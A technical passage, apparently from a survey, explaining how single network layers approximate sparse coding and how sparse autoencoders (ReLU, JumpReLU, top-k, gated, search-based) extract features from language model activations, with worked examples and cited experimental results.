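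*A Sparse Coding Interpretation of Neural Networks and Theoretical Implications* (Bowren, 2021) derives the same result from a probabilistic model and extends it to layers in which each unit has its own bias. If the noise has variance σ² and a coefficient follows an exponential distribution with mean m, the corresponding bias is −σ²/m. With a noise variance of 0.1, a bias of −0.5 corresponds to a mean coefficient of 0.2, and a bias of −0.1 to a mean of 1. An ordinary network can also learn a positive bias, which has no such interpretation because neither the variance nor the mean can be negative.

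Requiring the atoms to be orthonormal is also a severe restriction. An n-dimensional space can have at most n orthonormal atoms, so the dictionary can't be overcomplete. When Bowren trained an orthonormal dictionary on patches of natural images, some of the atoms looked like high-frequency noise and probably contributed little.

### Errors from overlapping atoms

When atoms overlap, a unit's inner product with the input includes a contribution from every other atom present:

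dᵢ·x = aᵢ + Σ (dᵢ·dⱼ)aⱼ, summing over all the other atoms j

ISTA removes the extra terms in its later rounds, but a single layer can remove them only by raising its threshold. For x = d₂, the units for d₁ and d₃ have inner products of 0.5, so the threshold must be at least 0.5 to set them to zero. That threshold would also set the unit for d₂ to zero when x = 0.4d₂. Full sparse coding with λ = 0.2 gives only d₂ a nonzero coefficient in both cases, with codes of (0, 0.8, 0) for x = d₂ and (0, 0.2, 0) for x = 0.4d₂.

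So a single layer needs the coefficients to be similar in size, as well as few in number. Suppose an input contains k atoms, with coefficients between s and t, from a dictionary with mutual coherence μ. The other atoms can lower an active unit's inner product by at most (k − 1)μt, so it is at least s − (k − 1)μt. The inner product of an absent atom is at most kμt. One threshold can separate the two groups if the first number is larger than the second, which rearranges to

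k < ½(1 + s/(μt))

Papyan and colleagues prove a condition of this form, with an extra term for noise. If all the coefficients are equal, it matches the condition for a unique sparsest code. If the smallest is a quarter of the largest, the limit on active atoms for the best possible dictionary of 512 atoms in 256 dimensions falls from 11 to 3. A layer that finds the right atoms will still get their coefficients wrong, because it has no step that refits them, and the bound on this error grows from layer to layer. *Dataless Model Selection with the Deep Frame Potential* (2020) uses the role of coherence in such bounds to compare network architectures without data.

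These are worst-case bounds, and typical inputs are easier. In *Sparse coding and autoencoders*, Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017) assumed random codes and a ReLU layer whose weights are close to an incoherent dictionary. They proved that, with a suitable negative bias, the probability that the active units match the atoms in the input approaches 1 as the dictionary grows. The codes must still be very sparse. In their simulations, the formula for the number of non-zero coefficients gives at most 2.3, for codes with up to 4,096 coefficients.

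### Adding the missing rounds

The full ISTA update can also take the form of a network layer, if the terms that contain a are collected in one matrix:

a ← S(Wx + Ma), with W = Dᵀ/L and M = I − DᵀD/L

M has an entry for every pair of units. In the three-atom example, the entry between d₂ and either neighbour is −1/3, so in each round the unit for d₂ subtracts a third of its activation from each of the other two. Ten rounds of ISTA are a ten-layer network in which every layer has the same weights and receives x.

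Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, trained a network of this kind instead of calculating its weights from the dictionary. The method, learned ISTA or LISTA, works as follows:

1. Run an exact algorithm to find the sparse code of every training input.
2. Build a network with the structure above and a small, fixed number of rounds.
3. Adjust W, M and the thresholds by gradient descent until the network's output is close to the exact codes.

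The trained network is faster because it specialises in the kind of input it was trained on. Moreau and Bruna (2016) point out that ISTA and its accelerated version do not use the distribution of the inputs, while a trained network can. Gregor and LeCun also trained a version based on coordinate descent, which updates one coefficient at a time. It reached the same error as the original method with a tenth of the computation. However, the code is approximate and may be poor for inputs unlike the training data.

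The matrix M lets units influence one another. LeCun's group at NYU had tried a simpler encoder, with a linear transform, a sigmoid (an S-shaped function) and an adjustable gain for each unit, and found that it generally didn't predict sparse codes. Gregor and LeCun say their system performs "a kind of approximate explaining away", which the simpler encoder couldn't do because its units didn't interact.

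Rozell and colleagues (2008) achieved the same competition with a circuit that runs continuously, the locally competitive algorithm. Each unit has an internal state uᵢ, similar to a neuron's voltage, and an activation aᵢ = S(uᵢ). The state changes according to

τ duᵢ/dt = dᵢ·x − uᵢ − Σ (dᵢ·dⱼ)aⱼ, summing over all the other atoms j

where τ sets the speed. The input drives the unit, a leak pulls its state back towards zero, and every active unit inhibits the units whose atoms overlap with its own. (If the overlap is negative, it excites them.) A unit below the threshold has no effect on the others, so the best-matching units usually become active first and hold their neighbours down.

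For x = d₂ and λ = 0.2, the states settle at (0.1, 1, 0.1) and the activations at (0, 0.8, 0), which is the code that ISTA found. Once the states stop changing, uᵢ − aᵢ equals the inner product of atom i with the residual. The soft threshold makes that difference exactly λ for a positive activation and at most λ in size for a silent unit. These are the conditions for a minimum of the L1 objective, which is why the two codes match. However, the circuit takes time to settle, and the strength of every connection has to match the overlap between two atoms.

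### Activation rules and their matching penalties

Most network designers keep the single pass and make its output sparse through the activation function or a term in the training loss. The table lists four common ways to do this, where z is the inner product of a unit's weights with the input. The first three matches are exact when codes are non-negative and atoms are orthonormal.

| Method | Activation | Penalty or constraint | Typical failure |
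|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | max(0, z − λ) | λ × sum of the activations | Active units have values that are too small |
| JumpReLU | z if z > θ, otherwise 0 | θ²/2 × number of active units | The threshold is hard to train |
| Top-k | z if among the k largest, otherwise 0 | At most k active units | Simple and complex inputs get the same k |
| Target firing rate | Usually a sigmoid | Each unit's average activation is close to ρ | One input can still activate many units |

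In a trained autoencoder, the L1 penalty is part of the loss and affects the activations only through the weights and biases that training produces. A unit's threshold doesn't have to equal the penalty coefficient λ, but the penalty still shrinks the activations.

**JumpReLU** is a hard threshold, so it leaves values above the threshold θ unchanged. It matches an L0 penalty, which adds a fixed amount c for each active unit. Leaving out a unit with value z adds z²/2 to the error, so including it lowers the total if z²/2 > c, which gives θ = √(2c). For example, a penalty of 0.02 per unit gives a threshold of 0.2.

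Hard thresholding avoids shrinkage, but that isn't always an advantage in a single pass. For x = d₂ and θ = 0.2, the code is (0.5, 1, 0.5) and the reconstruction is 1.5d₂, while soft thresholding gave 1.1d₂ because shrinkage offset some of the double counting. When thresholding finds the right atoms, Papyan and colleagues obtain a smaller error bound for the hard threshold than for the soft one. They suggest that networks use the ReLU anyway because a function with a jump is harder to train. A small change in θ has no effect on the output unless some z crosses it, so the ordinary gradient for θ is zero and training needs an approximation. Gated autoencoders also avoid shrinkage, by calculating which units are active separately from how strongly they are active.

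Makhzani and Frey introduced the k-sparse autoencoder in 2013. It computes Wx + b, keeps the k largest values, sets the rest to zero and decodes with the transposed weights. Choosing k sets the number of active units directly, without tuning λ, but every input then gets the same number, whether it is an image of a blank wall or a crowded street. Units outside the top k receive no gradient, so units that are rarely selected early in training can end up dead, meaning they are never active. Makhzani and Frey therefore started with a large k and lowered it gradually.

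**Target firing rate.** Many autoencoders from around 2010 had a penalty on each unit's average activation r over the whole dataset:

ρ log(ρ/r) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − r))

This penalty is zero when r equals the target ρ, say 0.05, and rises on either side. Unlike the other methods, it discourages dead units. But it controls how often each unit is active across inputs, not how many units are active for one input. The penalty would still be zero if one input in 20 activated every unit and the rest activated none. It would also be zero if every unit had an activation of 0.05 for every input, though the layer would then carry no information. Only the reconstruction error rules out such solutions.

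### Unprompted sparsity in transformers

Some layers become sparse without any of these methods. Li, You and colleagues studied transformers, the architecture behind current language models, in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2023). A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in a text or image, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The older type of feed-forward layer computes V·ReLU(Kᵀx), and Li and colleagues counted how many of the ReLU outputs were above zero.

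They trained T5, a language model from 2019, and ViT, an image classifier. In the base versions, each feed-forward layer has 3,072 units. ViT normally uses the GELU, so they replaced it with the ReLU, which lowered accuracy only from 47.78% to 47.58%. About half of T5's units were active before training. After training, an average of 2.7% were active, or about 83 units per layer, with layers ranging from 1.1% to 12.0%. ViT averaged 6.3%. Wider T5 models had more active units, but a smaller percentage of their units were active.

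Li and colleagues recorded activity in the first layer of a trained T5 on about 410,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). About 93.5% of the units were active less than a tenth of the time, but every unit was active at least occasionally, so dead units don't explain the sparsity.

The structure of the data doesn't fully explain the sparsity either. In every layer of ViT, fewer than 10% of units were active even when the labels were random or the images were random noise. When the model was given an endless supply of random images with random labels, which it could not memorise, the middle layers became denser, but still only roughly 10% to 20% of their units were active.

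Li and colleagues suspect that the sparsity arises from the early steps of training. At the start, each active unit adds a random vector vᵢ, scaled by its activation hᵢ, to an output still unrelated to the target, which on average only adds error. For the squared error, the expected gradient with respect to hᵢ is hᵢ times the average squared length of vᵢ. This is positive, so gradient descent lowers the activation. The argument holds only at initialisation, because the vectors vᵢ soon come to depend on the targets, so it doesn't explain why the sparsity lasts. Other researchers have since proposed explanations based on noise in training.

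Newer language models rarely have ReLU layers. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely used feed-forward layer of its type is SwiGLU, found in Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral, among others. Its hidden values are

h = (W₁x) ⊙ SiLU(W₂x), with SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The SiLU acts as a gate on the values in W₁x. It gives about −0.27 for an input of −1 and approaches zero for very negative inputs without reaching it. The GELU behaves similarly. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) reports that designers of large language models prefer such smooth functions because they allow finer control over a unit's response than strict sparsity does.

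Counting zeros is therefore useless for these models. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) instead measured what share of the hidden values, starting with the smallest, they could set to zero before average accuracy on nine tasks fell by more than 1% of its original level. The share ranged from 44% to 74% across 13 pretrained Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, and was generally higher in larger models. It was highest in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which still needed about 5,600 of the 21,504 units in each layer. These figures are not directly comparable with Li and colleagues' counts, because they include small nonzero values, but they suggest that the extreme sparsity of T5 is not typical of more recent models.

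A network's activation function can be changed after it has been chosen. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) cites several studies in which language models switched back to the ReLU with little loss of performance. *Stochastic activations* (2025) found that models do better when trained with the SiLU first and the ReLU for a final phase than when trained with the ReLU throughout. In both cases the aim is to save computation by skipping the ReLU's zeros.

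### A test for sparse coding

Sparse activations are not enough to make a layer a sparse coder. A reasonable test has three parts:

1. Few units are active for each input, not counting dead units.
2. The input can be rebuilt from the active units, as a weighted sum with one fixed atom per unit.
3. The units compete to explain the input, so that a unit becomes less active if another unit with an overlapping atom already accounts for what it responds to.

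One can test for competition by comparing a unit's activations for two inputs that match it equally well. In the three-atom example, d₂ and 0.5d₁ both have an inner product of 0.5 with d₁. With λ = 0.2, sparse coding gives the unit for d₁ an activation of 0 when the input is d₂, which the atom d₂ explains better, and 0.3 when the input is 0.5d₁. A ReLU layer with the atoms as its weights gives 0.3 for both. If the atoms are orthonormal, their units don't compete, and the ReLU layer needs only the first two parts.

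A layer can correct for some overlap by using weights that differ from its atoms. If the dictionary contained only d₁ and d₂, the unit for d₁ could have weights at right angles to d₂, so d₂ would have no effect on it. But with all three atoms, that unit would respond to d₃ as strongly as to d₁, with the opposite sign. Fixed weights apply the same correction to every input, whereas explaining away depends on which atoms are present.

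A randomly initialised ReLU layer with zero biases fails the first part because a random weight vector is as likely to have a negative inner product with the input as a positive one, so about half the units are active. Setting the threshold at 1.64 standard deviations of the inner products reduces this to about 5%. The layer can also pass the second part. If the weights are independent Gaussian numbers, the average of the units' weight vectors, each multiplied by its unit's activation, points in nearly the same direction as the input, and the match improves as the layer gets wider. A wide layer of random weights can therefore be sparse and still preserve its input without any training. It fails on competition, since each unit's activation depends only on the input and its own weights.

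A top-k layer is sparse by construction, and it can reconstruct its input if it was trained as part of an autoencoder. Li and colleagues trained transformers with a top-k step, and a T5 that kept only 64 units active per layer performed almost as well as the original. But those layers were trained to predict text, so they aren't guaranteed to reconstruct their input.

Units in a top-k layer compete only by rank. Suppose an input is the sum of an edge at strength 1 and an orthogonal texture at strength 0.6. The dictionary has an atom for each, plus a near-duplicate of the edge atom that has an inner product of 0.9 with it. The three atoms' inner products with the input are 1, 0.9 and 0.6, so a layer with k = 2 keeps both edge atoms and drops the texture. Orthogonal matching pursuit would choose the edge first and subtract it from the input. The duplicate's inner product with the remainder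 would then be 0, so the method would pick the texture next.

In a trained transformer, feed-forward layers like those of T5 clearly satisfy the first part, while layers that use SwiGLU satisfy it only loosely. Nothing in their training requires them to satisfy the second. A transformer adds each feed-forward layer's output to its input, so the layer itself doesn't have to preserve the input. In T5-Base the input has 768 dimensions, and 83 active atoms can rebuild it only if it lies close to the 83-dimensional space they span. The layers also fail the third part, because the activation of one unit doesn't affect another in the same layer. A ReLU unit depends only on one direction in the input, and a SwiGLU unit on two.

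## Sparse autoencoders as fast sparse coding of a network's activations

A sparse autoencoder applies sparse coding to the activations of a trained network, much as Olshausen and Field applied it to patches of photographs. Each data point is the network's activations at one layer for one token, and researchers hope that the atoms will be the network's features. The work on superposition gives a reason for this hope. If a layer's activations are x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … and few features are present at a time, the activations already have the form Da, with the feature directions as atoms and the feature strengths as a sparse code.

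An atom learned from photographs is a small picture, but one learned from activations is a direction in a space with hundreds or thousands of axes, and its numbers mean nothing to a human reader. Researchers therefore look at the texts that activate its latent (the hidden unit that supplies the atom's coefficient) and at which next tokens the atom makes more likely. Unlike with photographs, they can also test the reconstruction by putting it in place of the original activations, letting the network finish its calculation, and measuring how much worse its predictions become.

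### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

For an activation vector x, a standard sparse autoencoder computes

a = ReLU(W(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Da + c

The first line is the encoder, which is the one-pass thresholding layer of the previous section. The second is the decoder, which rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of atoms, the columns of D. The bias c is there because a network's activations don't average to zero. The encoder subtracts it, so the latents only have to describe how x differs from a fixed starting point. Gradient descent adjusts W, D and both biases to minimise the average over many tokens of

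‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

while every atom keeps a length of 1, for the same reason as in classical dictionary learning. Some designs use the transpose of D as W. Others learn W separately, which can correct for some of the overlap between atoms.

Sparse autoencoders are large. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, used 16,896 latents for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model whose layers pass on 768 numbers per token. That is 22 atoms per dimension, and it gives W and D about 13 million entries each. Training used 406 million tokens of web text.

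The loss has the same form as the classical objective, but sparse coding searches for the best code a for each input, whereas an autoencoder computes a with a fixed function. Training can improve the code only by changing the function's weights, which all inputs share. Statisticians call this approach amortised inference because the effort of training is spread over every later input.

The probabilistic interpretation also applies to sparse autoencoders. Their loss adds up one penalty per token, which amounts to a prior under which each token's code is independent of its neighbours', an assumption that didn't matter for separate image patches. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) point out that shuffling all of an image's patches would not change the loss of an autoencoder trained on a vision model. They added a penalty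 that favours similar codes in neighbouring patches, and a second component for local detail. This improved the recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 artificial settings, but the reconstructions of real activations lost some fine spatial detail.

### From word vectors to language models

Researchers applied sparse coding to learned representations before the current language models existed. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2018) applied it to word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. They argued that the vector of an ambiguous word such as "tie" is close to a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have. Sparse coding with about 2,000 atoms and at most five per word recovered many of these senses.

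Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), including Olshausen and LeCun, extended dictionary learning from fixed word vectors to a transformer in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. They learned a dictionary with non-negative codes from the vectors that BERT, a 2018 language model, produces for words in context. They still used an iterative algorithm to find each code. Some atoms corresponded to one sense of a word, and others to patterns that run through a whole passage.

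Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) replaced the search with an encoder in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They generated artificial data from a known set of overlapping features and showed that an autoencoder with an L1 penalty could recover those features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) then applied such autoencoders to the Pythia family of small language models. In automated scoring, the latents were easier to explain than the model's neurons or the directions found by principal component analysis.

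### Towards Monosemanticity

A few weeks later, the AI company Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), which made the method widely known. Its first author, Trenton Bricken, had also led the work on noise-trained networks described earlier. He and his colleagues studied a one-layer transformer whose feed-forward part had 512 ReLU neurons. They chose such a small model partly because only the final prediction comes after the layer, so they could calculate directly which tokens each atom promotes.

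They trained autoencoders on about 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 atoms, and analysed one with 4,096 atoms in the most detail. One of its latents responded to Arabic script, although no single neuron did. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

To compare latents with neurons more systematically, an annotator looked at examples without knowing which kind of unit they came from. The examples covered the whole range of each unit's activations, because a unit can respond consistently at its strongest activations but to unrelated things at weaker ones. The annotator proposed an explanation for each unit and scored it out of 14 for confidence, consistency, specificity and agreement with the tokens the unit promoted. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the annotator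 couldn't form a hypothesis. The latents also did better in a second test, in which a language model wrote explanations and then predicted activations from them.

To measure how much of what the layer does is captured by the latents, the group replaced the layer's activations with the reconstruction from the 4,096 atoms. The model kept 79% of the benefit it normally gets from the layer. With the largest dictionary and a weaker penalty, it kept 94.5%.

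Such percentages can make an autoencoder look better than it is, because the baseline is a model with the layer's output set to zero. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) gives the figures needed to calculate one for Pythia-70M. The model's prediction loss is normally 3.44 and rises to 12.73 when layer 3's output is set to zero. A standard autoencoder there recovers 94.7% of the difference, which leaves a loss of about 3.93. That is 0.49 above normal, so the model gives the correct next token almost 40% less probability on a geometric average.

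### Later versions of the encoder

In 2024 several groups changed the activation function, mainly to reduce L1 shrinkage, and so get a better reconstruction from the same number of active latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their gated version needed about half as many active latents as the original for a comparable reconstruction. Their later JumpReLU version did as well as or better than both gated and top-k autoencoders on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used top-k to train an autoencoder with 16 million latents on the activations of GPT-4. A later variant, BatchTopK, keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens, so a complex token can use more latents than a simple one.

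A gate needs its own training signal, because it only controls whether a latent is active. The usual solution is to apply the sparsity penalty to the gates and train them to produce a rough reconstruction of their own, with the atoms frozen. Wieciech and colleagues built a gated version with signed coefficients, and when they removed this second reconstruction, 98% of the latents died. With it, 16,384 signed latents reconstructed the activations of two language models at least as well as 32,768 non-negative ones in three of six tests and came close in the others, with far fewer dead latents. The positive and negative sides of a latent rarely had opposite meanings that a judge could name, so the saving in size didn't come mainly from pairs like "too high" and "too low".

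By 2026 sparse autoencoders had become "the standard tool" for extracting concepts from large models, according to Mencattini and colleagues. No single activation function is standard, and researchers compare ReLU, gated, JumpReLU and top-k versions side by side. Nearly all of these share a basic design of one linear map, one sparsifying step and a linear decoder.

### The amortisation gap

A fixed encoder may return a worse code than a search would find, and this difference is called the amortisation gap. For a given dictionary, one can measure the gap by averaging, over inputs, how far the objective for the encoder's code is above the minimum for that input.

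In the three-atom example with x = d₂ and λ = 0.2, an encoder with the atoms as its weights gave (0.3, 0.8, 0.3) and the search gave (0, 0.8, 0). The objective, with the same ½ in front of the squared error, is 0.285 for the first code and 0.18 for the second, so the gap for this input is 0.105.

The encoder has the smaller reconstruction error here because its code adds up to 1.1d₂, which is closer to the input than the search's 0.8d₂. Someone who compared only the errors would prefer the encoder, even though two of the three atoms in its code aren't needed. A higher threshold would remove those two atoms, but the encoder would then miss weaker inputs.

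Some papers use the term "amortisation gap" more loosely, to mean the difference between how well a search and an autoencoder recover the true features. This can be measured when those features are known, as in artificial data. But the two methods have usually learned different dictionaries, so the comparison does not isolate the encoder's effect.

### Why one layer cannot always find the best code

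Better weights can reduce the gap. O'Neill and colleagues prove that no choice of weights removes it altogether, under these assumptions:

1. Each input is an exact linear mixture of N possible sources, with no noise.
2. At most K of the sources are non-zero at once, where K is at least 2. The active ones can have any strengths.
3. The mixture has M dimensions, fewer than N, but its atoms satisfy the restricted isometry property, so that a search can recover the sources.
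4. The encoder is a single linear map followed by a nonlinearity.

The obstacle is that the linear map computes N pre-activations from only M numbers, so they can vary in at most M independent ways. The nonlinearity would have to recover from them N coefficients that vary in more than M independent ways.

The clock-face triangle from the first section is small enough to check by hand. Its arrows e₁, e₂ and e₃ add up to zero. If coefficients can't be negative and at most two are non-zero, every point in the plane has exactly one code, so the problem is solvable. Now try to choose weights w and a bias for the ReLU unit that should report the strength of e₁:

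1. For the input te₁, the output must be t for every positive t. So w·e₁ = 1 and the bias is zero.
2. For e₁ + e₂ the output must still be 1, so w·e₂ = 0.
3. For e₁ + e₃ it must also be 1, so w·e₃ = 0.
4. Since the arrows add up to zero, w·e₁ = −w·e₂ − w·e₃ = 0, which contradicts step 1.

Switching to JumpReLU or top-k doesn't help in this example, because both leave the selected pre-activations unchanged, and the contradiction is about those values. A search avoids this problem because it can treat e₁ differently depending on which other arrow is present.

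The theorem covers all possible sparse codes, so it doesn't rule out an encoder that works well on the inputs that actually occur. For the same reason, it doesn't conflict with the earlier result of Rangamani and colleagues, who assumed random codes. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the gap, which could be too small to matter, so experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### Stronger encoders on artificial data and GPT-2

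O'Neill and colleagues first made artificial data by mixing 16 sources, 3 of them active at a time, into 8 dimensions. To score each method, they matched each learned latent to one true source and averaged the correlations between the pairs. This average, called the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), is 1 for perfect recovery.

The experiments varied the information each method received. An encoder with a wide extra hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the standard encoder when the true codes were the training targets. When the true dictionary was provided instead, it scored nearly 10% higher, and a search that started from the standard encoder's output scored highest. When the methods had to learn both the atoms and the codes from 1,024 training examples, full sparse coding recovered the codes over 10% better than the rest. The gap was larger with 1,000 sources in 200 dimensions. These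 data suit the search because they contain no noise and every example has the same number of active sources.

The true sources of GPT-2's activations are unknown, so the comparison used reconstruction and interpretability. Sparse coding used the locally competitive algorithm to search for codes, with 100 steps per batch. To measure interpretability, one instance of GPT-4o explained each of 500 latents per method from its ten strongest activations, and a second instance used the explanation to predict which new examples would activate the latent.

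| Method | Reconstruction error (normalised) | Mean active latents | Dead latents | Median explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard encoder | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| Encoder with a hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Search | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% | about 0.6 |

The encoder with a hidden layer did better than the standard one on every measure except dead latents. The search is harder to rank because it had the highest error but used about half as many latents. None of its coefficients were exactly zero, so the count leaves out those below 0.00001. O'Neill and colleagues say they hadn't optimised the search for this scale and can't yet explain why the hidden layer helped interpretability so much. The explanations were based on only the strongest activations, so the interpretability scores come from a less demanding test than the full-range one in *Towards Monosemanticity*.

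### More data, and a search with the same atoms

An autoencoder might do worse only because it has seen too few examples. To test this, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, mixed 100 artificial sources, 10 active at a time, into 47 dimensions. They compared autoencoders with classical dictionary learning on training sets of 100 to 100,000 examples. The dictionary learning was based on FISTA, a faster version of ISTA that extrapolates from its last two steps.

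The FISTA-based method's MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 examples to about 0.98 with 1,000. ReLU and top-k autoencoders levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45 however much data they had, and the JumpReLU version fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. In a separate test that varied the number of dimensions, searches with the true dictionary became nearly perfect once that number passed the level theory predicts, while the autoencoders stayed between 0.2 and 0.5.

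To test whether the encoder or the dictionary caused the errors, Barin-Pacela and colleagues froze each autoencoder's atoms and replaced its encoder with FISTA. The MCC hardly changed, at roughly 0.15 to 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for the method that had learned its own dictionary. Varying the penalty across three orders of magnitude made at most a modest difference. They conclude that the autoencoders had learned atoms pointing in the wrong directions, which no search for codes can correct.

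An encoder can contribute to such errors during training. In the three-atom example, the encoder's code (0.3, 0.8, 0.3) overshoots the input by 0.1d₂, so gradient descent on the reconstruction error moves d₁ and d₃ away from d₂. Sparse coding would have given d₁ and d₃ coefficients of zero, leaving them unchanged. Even a perfect dictionary can therefore drift if a poor encoder supplies the codes. The swap test can't detect this, because it replaces the encoder only after training.

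The ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders were poor examples of their kind, which is a reason to be careful with the conclusion. With a penalty coefficient of only 0.0001, they activated about 90% of their latents in the 100-source setting, where 10% should have been active. A stronger penalty might have given better atoms.

The top-k autoencoder doesn't fit the explanation either. With 100 sources, its atoms were close to the true ones (average cosine similarity 0.93), and a search using those atoms reached an MCC of about 0.87 on combinations of sources absent from training. The autoencoder's own codes scored no more than 0.45 in the sample-size test. These figures come from separate experiments, but they suggest that the encoder was the weaker part of this version at this scale. With 5,000 sources the difference disappeared, because neither the autoencoders nor the FISTA-based method found the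 right directions.

On real language models the differences were much smaller. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the codes to sort texts into categories, such as the topic of a news story. On Gemma 2 2B, the average accuracy over eight datasets was 95.8% with FISTA-based codes, 94.6% with top-k autoencoder codes, and 95.6% with the raw activations. On Pythia-70M the FISTA-based codes led by less than 0.2 percentage points. A classifier can combine many latents, so it may do well even if individual latents are wrong.

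### What a search gains on a language model, and what it costs

Mendoza-Smith measured the gap in the stricter sense by running different methods on the same frozen atoms. His main aim was to save memory, so each atom in an expander autoencoder is non-zero in only a few fixed, randomly chosen positions, for example 7 of the 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M. This also reduces the computation needed for a search, because an inner product with such an atom takes only 7 multiplications.

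The encoder and the search each chose 64 of 4,096 atoms per token. The search was orthogonal matching pursuit, which runs faster when it adds several atoms per round instead of one. At the extreme, it chooses all 64 at once and refits once. The error in this table is the length of the residual divided by the length of the activation vector.

| Method | Relative error | Tokens per second | Slowdown |
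|---|---|---|---|
| Trained encoder | 0.570 | 1,800,000 | 1× |
| All 64 atoms at once, then refit | 0.546 | 689,000 | 2.6× |
| 4 atoms per round | 0.465 | 54,000 | 33× |
| 1 atom per round | 0.458 | 13,300 | 135× |

The method in the second row is nearly equivalent to keeping the encoder's atoms and refitting their coefficients. It chose 82% of the same atoms as the encoder, and Mendoza-Smith attributes its gain of 0.024 to the better coefficients, although the other 18% of the atoms may have contributed. The full search gained 0.112, so refitting accounts for at most about a fifth of the gap. Most of the rest comes from choosing atoms against the residual, a form of explaining away that a single layer can't do. Adding four atoms per round achieves 94% of the full gain with a quarter of the computation.

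For an ordinary autoencoder with no restriction on its atoms, the full search reduced the error from 0.365 to 0.279, but it processed only 207 tokens per second, and the encoder was almost 11,000 times faster. On one graphics processor, the search would take eight weeks to process a billion tokens, and the encoder would take seven and a half minutes.

A lower error also improved the language models' predictions. In Qwen2.5-3B, whose layers pass on 2,048 numbers, an expander autoencoder with 16,384 atoms of 7 entries each recovered 82.8% of the lost performance with its encoder and 90.1% with the search. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 60.8% and 72.6%. With a small unrestricted dictionary of 240 atoms, the gains were only 0.3 and 0.5 percentage points. A small gap is expected in this case because fixed weights can largely correct for overlap when there are fewer atoms than dimensions.

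None of these tests on language models shows that the search's atoms are the right ones, because a search can always lower the error further by combining atoms, whether or not the network represents anything along them. On the artificial data, better codes for the wrong atoms brought the result hardly any closer to the truth.

### Autoencoders that unroll matching pursuit

A compromise is to build a few steps of search into the encoder and train the dictionary through them, as Gregor and LeCun did with ISTA. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) does this with matching pursuit. Its encoder uses the older form of the method, which never refits a coefficient after setting it.

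Because the encoder compares atoms with the residual, it avoids the near-duplicate atoms that a top-k layer can activate together. The order of selection may also carry information, since the first atoms tend to capture the broad category and later ones the finer details. This suits features that form a hierarchy.

Without refitting, overlapping atoms get distorted coefficients. Suppose two atoms have an inner product of 0.5, and the input contains the first at strength 1 and the second at strength 0.5. The first gets a coefficient of 1.25, because part of the second counts towards it, and the second then gets only 0.375. Orthogonal matching pursuit would correct both to their true values. Barin-Pacela and colleagues object that matching pursuit's code isn't the minimum of any fixed objective and depends on the order of selection, whereas FISTA's code minimizes an explicit objective. They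 also note that a wrong early choice distorts all later ones.

The speed comparison is less clear. FISTA needs 100 to 300 iterations and a learned version of ISTA needs 10 to 20, but each iteration of either method updates every coefficient. Matching pursuit needs one iteration per active atom. Each iteration takes much less computation, but they have to run one after another, which uses graphics processors inefficiently.

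### The case for a cheap encoder

The obvious argument for using a trained encoder rather than a search is speed. Finding out when a latent is active means running the encoder on millions or billions of tokens, and anyone monitoring a model in use has to keep up with it as it runs. Mendoza-Smith recommends the trained encoder for live use and reserves the search for offline analysis.

*Towards Monosemanticity* gives a different argument, that a search might be too strong. It might extract information from the activations that the network itself can't access, since the network's next step is also a linear map followed by a nonlinearity. The latents would then describe features that the network doesn't use, even if their meaning is clear.

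How much this matters depends on how tightly the network packs its features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give theoretical estimates for a million possible features with 100 present at a time. A search needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear readout needs about 20,000. Both figures are rough because they leave out unknown constants, but a typical layer falls between them, with around 4,000 dimensions. If a network did store that many features, only a nonlinear method could read them all, and a single layer of the same network would face the same limit as a linear readout.

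O'Neill and colleagues consider the restriction too strict. They argue that a layer's activations result from many rounds of attention and feed-forward processing, so there is no reason to expect one linear map to decode them. They say their results on GPT-2 "refute the assumption" that interpretability requires a simple encoder. The results do count against that assumption, since the encoder with a hidden layer had the most explainable latents. But they don't resolve the concern in *Towards Monosemanticity*, because an explanation score measures whether people or models can describe when a latent is active, and a feature can be easy to describe without affecting anything the network does. Testing whether it does requires changing the feature and observing the output.

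Training and analysis can use different methods. Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained ordinary autoencoders, then searched for the codes with the learned atoms held fixed. This leaves the decoder unchanged for experiments that add an atom to a model's activations. An autoencoder's atoms can also be a starting point for learning better ones. In the test with 100 sources, Barin-Pacela and colleagues started their FISTA-based learning from a top-k autoencoder's dictionary and reached an MCC of 0.94 within 5 rounds of updates, compared with about 50 when starting from random atoms.

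## Whether a sparse dictionary recovers the features a network uses

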